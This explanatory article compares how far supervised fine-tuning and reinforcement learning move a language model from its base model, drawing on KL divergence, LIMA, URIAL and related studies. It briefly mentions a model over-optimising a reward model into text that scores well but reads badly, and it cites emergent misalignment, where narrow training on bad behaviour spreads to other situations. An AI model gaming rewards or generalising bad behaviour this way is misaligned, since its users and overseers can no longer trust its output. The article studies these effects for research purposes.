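# Does supervised fine-tuning preserve the base model's behaviour better than reinforcement learning?

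## What the claim says and how two models' behaviour is compared

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further towards a narrower goal, usually answering questions and following instructions. The two main methods of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT raises the probability of example answers that people or other models have written. In RL, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

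A common claim is that a model trained with SFT alone still answers much as its base model would, while RL moves it further away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) conclude the reverse from experiments in *RL's Razor*, where RL left a model closer to its starting point than SFT did at equal performance on the new task. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what "answers as the base model would" means, since a fine-tuned model can be near its base by one measure and far from it by another.

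### How a base model answers a prompt

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

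$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before that position. The model is written $\pi$ and is called a policy in the RL literature. A model has a distribution over answers to each prompt rather than a single answer, so comparing two models' behaviour means comparing their distributions prompt by prompt.

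A base model's distribution is over continuations of a text, which need not be replies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model would answer that it is Paris. Lambert also shows a real case in which two models give the right name but behave very differently. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

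A user can get replies from a base model by changing the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the user writes several questions with their answers before the new question, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation. A bare question and a few-shot prompt are therefore different tasks for a base model, even when the final question is identical.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the comparison can depend on the base model's prompt. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT and asked human labellers which model's outputs they preferred. The labellers chose the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When the researchers put a few-shot prefix before each instruction to GPT-3, the figure fell to 71%, although GPT-3 itself had not changed. Two of the researchers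 had found the prefix in a small competition in which each spent an hour with the model. A longer search might have closed more of the gap, so the 71% is best read as an upper estimate of what fine-tuning added on those prompts.

### What each kind of fine-tuning changes

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that pretraining uses, on different data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

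Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution from which the example answers come. The loss is small when the model gives the example answers high probability, and smallest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as it appears in the data. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to produce the answers and not the prompts.

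The starting model appears nowhere in this formula. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* concludes that if the example answers lie far from what the model would have produced, nothing in the loss favours a solution close to the starting model. In practice, mild training keeps an SFT model near its starting point. Lambert puts the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, at 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. How mild the training is varies a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues went through their roughly 13,000 SFT prompts sixteen times because labellers preferred the results, even though the model's loss on held-out examples had begun to worsen after one pass.

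RL usually works through a policy-gradient loss, which Shenfeld and colleagues set beside the SFT loss to bring out the differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The answers $y$ now come from the model itself, which makes them on-policy data, whereas SFT examples from a person or another model are off-policy. The factor $A(x,y)$ is the advantage, which measures how the reward of answer $y$ compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. If a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets four right, the right answers have a positive advantage and become more probable, while the wrong ones have a negative advantage and become less probable. Training cannot directly reinforce an answer that the model never samples, because that answer never gets a reward.

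The two common forms of RL for language models differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or a program passes its tests.

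A reward model is only an approximation to what people like, and a model trained hard against it can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. The quantity they maximise is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

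where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model with which the run began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

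The exact solution to the objective with the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer to a prompt by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the corollary that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does this solution. In principle, then, RL with a KL penalty can make poor answers very rare but not impossible.

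The guarantee depends on the KL penalty, which developers increasingly leave out, so "RL" in the claim can mean training with or without one. In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, and that the makers of the recent Chinese models GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 train without one. His own group found in training an agent called TMax that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set $\beta$ to zero. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to concentrate on a few outcomes comes from maximising average reward. A KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

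Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution as RL with a KL penalty but involves neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the model during training. It works on pairs of answers to one prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Let $s(y)$ be the logarithm of the model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's probability for the same answer, so that $s(y)$ is positive when training has made the answer more likely. The loss is then

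$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The average runs over the pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. Because only this gap matters, the loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. Lambert describes runs in which this happens, with the rejected answer losing more probability than the chosen one. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. DPO is thus neither plain imitation nor strictly RL, and evidence about it does not settle the claim about either.

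### Three readings of the claim

On the strict reading, the SFT model gives each answer to a prompt about as often as the base model does. This is false almost by design for ordinary assistant training and bare questions, because developers use SFT to make the model answer the question about France with "Paris" instead of following it with a question about Germany. The strict reading is more likely to hold on prompts where SFT has little to change, such as a few-shot prompt that the base model already answers.

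On the weaker "selection" reading, the SFT model gives answers that the base model would also give under some suitable prompt, so fine-tuning picks out one of the many kinds of text the base model can already produce. The capital-of-France case fits this reading but contradicts the strict one. Almost any model will repeat an answer that its prompt already contains, so the selection reading is trivially true of almost every model unless the allowed prompts are limited. A fair test fixes the kind of prompt beforehand, for example a short prefix with worked examples from other questions, and then checks whether the base model's answers match the SFT model's.

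Read as a comparison, the claim is that SFT changes behaviour less than RL does, though both changes could be large. Testing this requires deciding what to hold equal. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Comparing the methods with equal compute, or comparing the SFT and RL stages of a typical commercial model, could give a different result.

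If the strict reading holds, so does the selection reading, because the unchanged prompt is already a suitable one. But the selection reading can hold without the strict one. The comparative reading is independent of the selection reading, as a small calculation shows.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of which A and B are correct and C is wrong. The base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it is right 80% of the time. All three fine-tuned models in the table are right every time.

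| Model | A | B | C | KL(tuned ‖ base), nats | Entropy, nats | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Always answers B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers in their base proportions | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Always answers A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

If SFT trains on data in which every answer is B and reaches the minimum of its loss, the resulting model always answers B. Its KL divergence from the base model is $\ln(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. A model that always answers A has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$, which is smaller because the base model already preferred A. Sampling from the base model and discarding every C keeps A and B in the proportion 5 to 3, and the resulting distribution has a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among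 all distributions that are always correct, the one that keeps the correct answers in their original proportions has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

They also prove, under idealised conditions, that policy-gradient training ends at this nearest solution. The conditions matter, as the simplest possible model shows. It has one adjustable score per answer, and a higher score makes that answer more probable. The average policy-gradient step changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for C, A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, B's rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and C's falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A becomes more likely relative to B although both are equally correct, and with continued steps like this the model drifts towards always answering A. With a KL penalty, the best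 model keeps A and B in their original proportion. When $\beta$ is 0.5, it gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.60, 0.36 and 0.03.

Whether SFT or RL stays closer to the base model therefore depends on the SFT data and on how the RL run behaves. If SFT uses all-B data and RL ends at the nearest solution, SFT moves the model more than five times as far in KL, so the comparative reading is false. The selection reading is still true, since the base model already answers B to the same prompt three times in ten. If SFT instead uses the base model's own correct answers and RL collapses onto A, SFT ends at a KL of 0.22 and RL at 0.69, so the comparative reading is true. The strict reading is false in both cases, if only because the model no longer answers C.

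In the other direction, KL(base ‖ tuned) is infinite for all three fine-tuned models, because the sum runs over the base model's answers and C, which the base gives a fifth of the time, has probability zero after tuning. Real language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the figure is large but finite. If the fine-tuned models keep a probability of 0.01 for each answer they otherwise exclude, KL(base ‖ tuned) is about 2.2 for the model that nearly always answers B, 1.3 for the one that nearly always answers A, and 0.4 for the one that keeps both A and B.

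### What the measures capture and miss

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of policy-gradient training, explains that the two directions of KL respond to different changes. KL(reference ‖ tuned) grows when the tuned model gives too little probability to text the reference supports, while KL(tuned ‖ reference) grows when the tuned model produces text that is unlikely under the reference. If a tuned model loses half of its base model's repertoire but produces nothing new, KL(tuned ‖ reference) is moderate and KL(reference ‖ tuned) is very large.

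Many papers call the two directions of KL divergence "forward" and "reverse", terms that are easy to misread. Lambert shows that SFT minimises a forward KL and that RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. Both measure distance to the training target, which is the data for SFT and the reference model reweighted by reward for RL. Minimising forward KL pushes a model to cover everything in its target. SFT therefore pushes the model to cover the example answers, but does not ensure that the model keeps answers that only the base model would have given.

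Researchers estimate KL(tuned ‖ base) by sampling answers from the tuned model and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for them. The estimate holds only for the prompts they chose, and a model can match its base on mathematics but differ from it in conversation. The KL for a whole answer is also summed over its tokens, so results from a study with short answers are not directly comparable to results from one with long answers. The total doesn't show what changed, and a large KL can reflect a new style with much the same content. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes an analysis that compared a model with and without access to the problem's solution. Style words such as "wait" and "alright" showed higher divergence than mathematical words such as "exponent" and "logarithm".

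Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. It requires no comparison with the base model, and for that reason it cannot tell which answer has won. In the table, always answering A and always answering B have the same entropy, although one lies much further from the base. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* connects the two measures:

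$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_0(y)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. KL therefore rises when the tuned model's entropy falls, and also when its answers become ones that the original model found improbable.

Output diversity is a practical measure related to entropy. Researchers sample many answers to one prompt and count the distinct ones, or score how similar they are. A measure based on meaning can treat two paraphrases as one answer, whereas entropy treats them as two. The result depends heavily on which similarity score is used, and a model that produces nonsense can look very diverse.

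A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers take the confidence either from the model's probabilities or from a figure the model states in words, and the two can differ. Two models can be equally well calibrated yet answer most questions differently, so good calibration after fine-tuning does not prove that behaviour has stayed the same.

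The most common measure is accuracy on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, where a drop counts as forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used six standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and found that KL on the new task predicts the drop. Accuracy misses any change in behaviour that doesn't affect the score, so it can't distinguish the three fine-tuned models in the example, which all have perfect accuracy.

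Accuracy also depends on both ability and format. Lambert notes that changing a prompt's layout can take a model's score from 60% to near zero. Evaluators usually score a base model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the listed options, but they let a fine-tuned model write an answer and check the text. A comparison of scores from these two procedures measures the procedures as well as the models.

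### Base models and starting models

Many papers use "base" for whatever model a fine-tuning run began with, which is often not a base model in the sense of the claim. Shenfeld and colleagues refer throughout to divergence from the "base" model, but their language experiments began with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their results show how far a second round of training moves an assistant, which is only indirect evidence of how far a first round moves a model that has only been pretrained.

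The KL penalty in RLHF raises the same issue. Ouyang and colleagues measured it from their SFT model, not from GPT-3, and Lambert confirms that the reference is most often an instruction-tuned model. Such a penalty limits how far RL moves the model from the SFT model, but ignores how far SFT has already moved it from the base. The two distances do not simply add up, because an RL stage can move a model far from its SFT starting point while bringing it closer to the base.

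After RL lowered their model's scores on several public benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, which greatly reduced these drops. Other developers skip SFT. Lambert shows an RL run that began directly from the base model OLMo-2-7B, with $\beta$ set to zero. The reward climbed over about a million sampled answers, while the divergence from the base rose and then fluctuated. In runs like this the starting model is the base model, so the measured divergence is the distance that the claim is about.

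## The view that supervised fine-tuning selects from what the base model already does

The best argument that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserves the base model's behaviour better than reinforcement learning is that SFT selects from what the model already does. Pretraining text contains explanations, exam answers, forum quarrels, recipes and stories about robots, and a model that predicts all of it well must be able to write in all of those ways. On this view, SFT adds little to what the model can do. It makes helpful answers far more likely than other kinds of writing, while the facts and skills in those answers still come from pretraining.

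### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for turning a base model into an assistant, then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. This led them to the testable prediction that if fine-tuning mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough.

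The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no RL. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 answers themselves. They wanted varied prompts and answers that shared the style of a helpful assistant.

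Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants of early 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Those assistants are long obsolete, so the figures are useful only for showing how far 1,000 examples took a base model at the time. LIMA also handled prompts unlike its training examples. The researchers rated 45% of its answers to 20 such prompts as excellent and 20% as failures, compared with 50% and 12% on a random sample of 50 test prompts. The model could hold a conversation of several turns, although none of the 1,000 examples contained one.

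This is indirect evidence for the selection reading, because Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with other assistants, not with LLaMA under a good prompt. Their result shows that a little data is enough to make a competitive assistant, but not how much the training changed the model. LIMA was trained for up to fifteen passes over the same examples, and even a small dataset repeated that often could in principle change a model a great deal.

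### Fine-tuning as the choice of a character

In a second version of the view, fine-tuning selects a character or a world. Jozdien (2022), in *Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on polite and uncontroversial text. Asked whether bugs are real, the tuned model often equivocated, with great confidence. Jozdien argues that a base model has a distribution over the worlds its text might come from, and that fine-tuning data acts as further evidence about which world it is. Polite, hedging text makes polite, hedging worlds more likely. Jozdien adds that the distribution also narrows, because training weights the new data heavily. Selection can therefore remove much of the variety in a model's output even if it adds nothing new.

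Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, give a fuller account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that to predict text by and about people, a model has to represent their aims, beliefs and manner. In their example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a short story in which David must decide whether to recommend a former colleague for a job David wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. They call the characters a model can simulate this way personas. On their account, fine-tuning refines one persona, the Assistant, and a chatbot user is mostly talking to that character.

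The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats pretraining as the source of a distribution over personas and each training example as evidence about which one the Assistant is. In symbols, for a prompt $x$, an example answer $y$ and a hypothesis $h$ about the Assistant's character,

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

Suppose that, before training, a helpful character writes the Assistant's lines 10% of the time and a careless one writes them 90% of the time. The helpful character would give the example answer with probability 0.5, and the careless one with probability 0.05. Training on one example then raises the helpful character's share from 10% to about 53%, and a second such example raises it to about 92%. Neither character has changed, but the model's typical answer now comes from the helpful one. Gradient training only approximates this kind of Bayesian updating,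 but the calculation shows why a few examples might change a model's behaviour substantially.

Some of the evidence for this account is hard to explain if fine-tuning only teaches a model habits of responding. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training contained no examples of German answers. They also cite emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other situations.

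Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break this activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Autoencoders built on a pretrained model usually still work on its fine-tuned version, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves most of these concepts in place. Marks and colleagues also report that Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' activity that marks the Assistant character. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

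Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case the research would overstate how much carries over. They also accept that fine-tuning can teach new capabilities, such as the syntax Anthropic uses for calling software tools, and leave open how fully the Assistant persona explains a model's behaviour. Their account is also difficult to refute because it can explain even behaviour that fits no ordinary character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct, they attribute the contradiction to a failed attempt to simulate a character. The account therefore needs support from more direct comparisons between base and tuned models.

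### Comparing the two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made such a comparison on 1,000 instructions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers the question by greedy decoding, which means that it always takes its most probable next token.
2. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and all the tokens the tuned model has written so far.
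3. The base model ranks every possible next token by probability, and the researchers look up the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
4. They call the position unshifted if the rank is first, marginal if it is second or third, and shifted if it is lower.

They tested three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each. In one pair, the tuned model, Meta's Llama-2-chat, had been trained with RLHF as well as supervised fine-tuning. Compared with its base model, Llama-2, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted.

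The other two pairs involve models trained with SFT alone. These are Vicuna, also made from Llama-2, and Mistral-Instruct, made from Mistral. For both, Lin and colleagues report only a range of shifted positions that also covers Llama-2-chat. They first gave this range as 5–7%, then as 5–8% in the version published in 2024, which fits Llama-2-chat's 7.8% better. The two SFT models therefore had about as few shifted positions as the RLHF model, or slightly fewer.

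The same kinds of token shifted in all three pairs. Most expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "To" and "cannot". In Llama-2-chat's answers, they included opening greetings and thanks, and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. Factual words were mostly unshifted. Asked which dog breed is smallest, Llama-2-chat wrote "Chihuahua", which the base model also ranked first at that point, and the tokens giving the dog's weight and length were mostly unshifted. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice had an average rank better than fifth in the base model's list, and towards the end of long answers the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

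These figures describe a base model that is continuing the tuned model's answer. When it ranks "Chihuahua", its context already contains an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", which prompts it to continue a reply. Without that opening, the base model might have repeated the question or written new ones, and never produced the word. Small differences also compound. If the base model's top choice matched the tuned model's at each position independently with probability 0.777, greedy decoding from the base model would reproduce the first ten tokens of an answer 8% of the time and the first twenty less than 1% of the time. In real answers the chance is lower, because the shifts cluster at the start.

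Comparing ranks also misses differences in probability. If the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives it 0.99, the position counts as unshifted as long as "Paris" comes first in both lists. A user who samples answers from the two models would still see very different behaviour. A small share of shifted tokens is also compatible with a large difference in skill. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess, where a strong program might agree with a weak one on 95% of moves, yet it could still be hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and to what.

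### Prompting the base model instead of training it

If SFT only selects, a suitable prompt should make the same selection without training. Lin and colleagues tested this by putting the same 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, before every question. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT, including one that declines a harmful request and offers other advice. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 instructions designed to provoke harmful replies. The table gives the averages over all six qualities.

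| Base model | Base with a plain template | Base with the URIAL prompt | Tuned by SFT alone | Tuned by SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna) | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | not tested |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | not tested | 4.67 |

The prompt closed most of the gap for the smaller Llama-2 and more than closed it for the other two models. The style of the worked examples mattered a great deal, since the smaller Llama-2 scored only 3.18 with three plainly written ones. The choice of questions seems to have mattered less, since Mistral scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples in the original style.

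This comes close to a fair test of the selection reading, because the researchers fixed the prompt beforehand and used it for every question. But it compares grades, and two models can earn the same grade with different answers. Lin and colleagues describe one case where the models were asked whether Facebook had changed its company name. Mistral with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, while Mistral-Instruct said the name had not changed. They suspect that SFT had made the model forget something it knew. They also accept that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still require training.

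### Training on answers alone or on one task

Hewitt and colleagues used SFT to train models on answers alone, without instructions, so nothing in the data showed which answer fitted which request. The models still followed new instructions reasonably well, although the researchers had expected nonsense.

They measured this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges which of two answers is better. They compared each model with the same base model after ordinary SFT on the same dataset, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, won fewer than 10% of comparisons. After training on answers alone, they won more than 40%.

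The base model's probabilities seem to explain this. Hewitt and colleagues found that a base model already gives a good answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to some other instruction, though it gives text that is not an answer an even higher probability. In an invented example, the fitting answer has a probability of 0.2%, an unrelated answer 0.01%, and everything else, such as further questions, 99.79%. If training on answers makes all text in the form of an answer 10,000 times more likely relative to the rest, the fitting answer rises to about 91% and the unrelated one to under 5%. The fitting answer is still 20 times as likely as the unrelated one, as it was in the base model, even though the training data never showed which answer belongs to which instruction.

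In a second experiment, they trained separate models, each on one narrow task: writing short Python programs, solving school mathematics problems, writing poems from their titles, writing recipes from their titles, or generating chess games from the players' ratings. All except the chess model then roughly followed many kinds of instructions. When asked for tiramisu, a model tuned on school mathematics mostly produced a normal-looking recipe. This behaviour resembles neither the training data nor the base model's response to a bare instruction, and its most likely source is the base model's general ability to answer.

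Finally, they wrote a set of rules by hand, about twenty lines of Python, and combined it with an untrained base model at every token:

$$q(w) \propto \pi_0(w)\, r(w)$$

$w$ is a candidate for the next token, $\pi_0(w)$ is its probability under the base model given the text so far, and $r(w)$ is its probability under the rules. $q(w)$ is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all candidates sum to one. The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the answer over 250 tokens, because base models tend to continue for too long. The second lowers the probability of a few tokens at every position, including formatting symbols and words like "I" and "should". The third penalises words that the answer has already used. None of the rules depends on the meaning of the instruction. With these rules, Llama-2 beat a version of itself fine-tuned on the LIMA examples about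 24% of the time.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that SFT learns these particular rules. Their result shows only that a very simple change to a base model's distribution can be enough to make it follow instructions. This strongly supports the selection reading for the ability to give a relevant reply. However, the replies were of modest quality, and none of these experiments measured whether the models had improved at anything difficult.

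### Tasks on which more examples keep helping

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested harder skills by fine-tuning base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, using up to 10,000 examples per task. Accuracy kept rising with more examples, whereas it should have levelled off early if the LIMA corollary held for these tasks. It followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. With $b = 5$, each tenfold increase in examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6 until accuracy nears its ceiling.

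They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

One comparison in the study weakens much of the evidence for the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples, and separately on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. A judge that favours an assistant's style this strongly can miss a threefold difference in accuracy. AlpacaEval win rates and the URIAL grades also come from language-model judges, and human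 judges may have a milder form of the same bias.

The power law contradicts the corollary that a few examples are enough, but it is weaker evidence against the selection view itself. Accuracy rises whenever correct answers become more probable, even if the base model already produced them some of the time, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow that the models may have learned to apply their reasoning more effectively. A side result is also consistent with selection. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, while a version tuned on multi-step questions answered 32% correctly, although its tuning data contained nothing about later events. The gain cannot have come from new facts in the examples, so it must reflect better use of what the model already had, or better guessing.

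In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what share of fine-tuning is superficial. A language model's earlier layers compute an internal summary of the text, and its final layer converts that summary into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the earlier layers of the base Llama-2 fixed and trained only the final layer to match Llama-2-chat's probabilities. They counted whatever the base model gained this way as superficial, because the processing that relates tokens to each other had not changed.

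The new final layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement on tests of toxic and harmful answers. On average, it recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and 58% of the improvement on GSM8K. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, and the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. Later differences were harder to remove. In one problem about pastry prices, the modified base model laid out the same steps as the chat model, then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

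These percentages depend on defining superficial knowledge as whatever one layer can express, and there is no strong reason to define it that way. A method's failure to bring out an ability also doesn't prove that the base model lacks it. The tuned model was Llama-2-chat, which was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the percentages describe their combined effect.

### Measuring what fine-tuning has to add in bits

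Much of this dispute comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both with a quantity of information:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is a target score, $\theta$ is a model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use those weights. The formula gives the length of the shortest such program that reaches the target score. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

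Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs of three kinds and used the shortest as an upper limit. One kind contains a compressed prompt, another a compressed set of training examples, and the third a small set of extra weights. Each program's size includes the script and its data but not standard software libraries.

Without any adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations. The best of the shortest programs were mostly prompts. Training on subsets of the data worked best at middle lengths, and adding weights worked best at the longest.

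The objection from the power law doesn't defeat the definition, because the definition specifies a target score, and a task can require a short program to reach one level of accuracy and a longer one to reach a higher level. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much larger programs brought no substantial improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' approach of retraining only the final layer on Olmo3-7B, and the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. The approach's failures are therefore weak evidence about what the base model contains.

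Some of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results fit the hypothesis less well. The pretrained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, needed about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%, which is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. After the developers' own fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either SmolLM3 or Olmo3-7B. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and that later training reduces the number of bits needed to reach it. They note that the developers' fine-tuning data included training examples for GSM8K, which could explain part of the effect.

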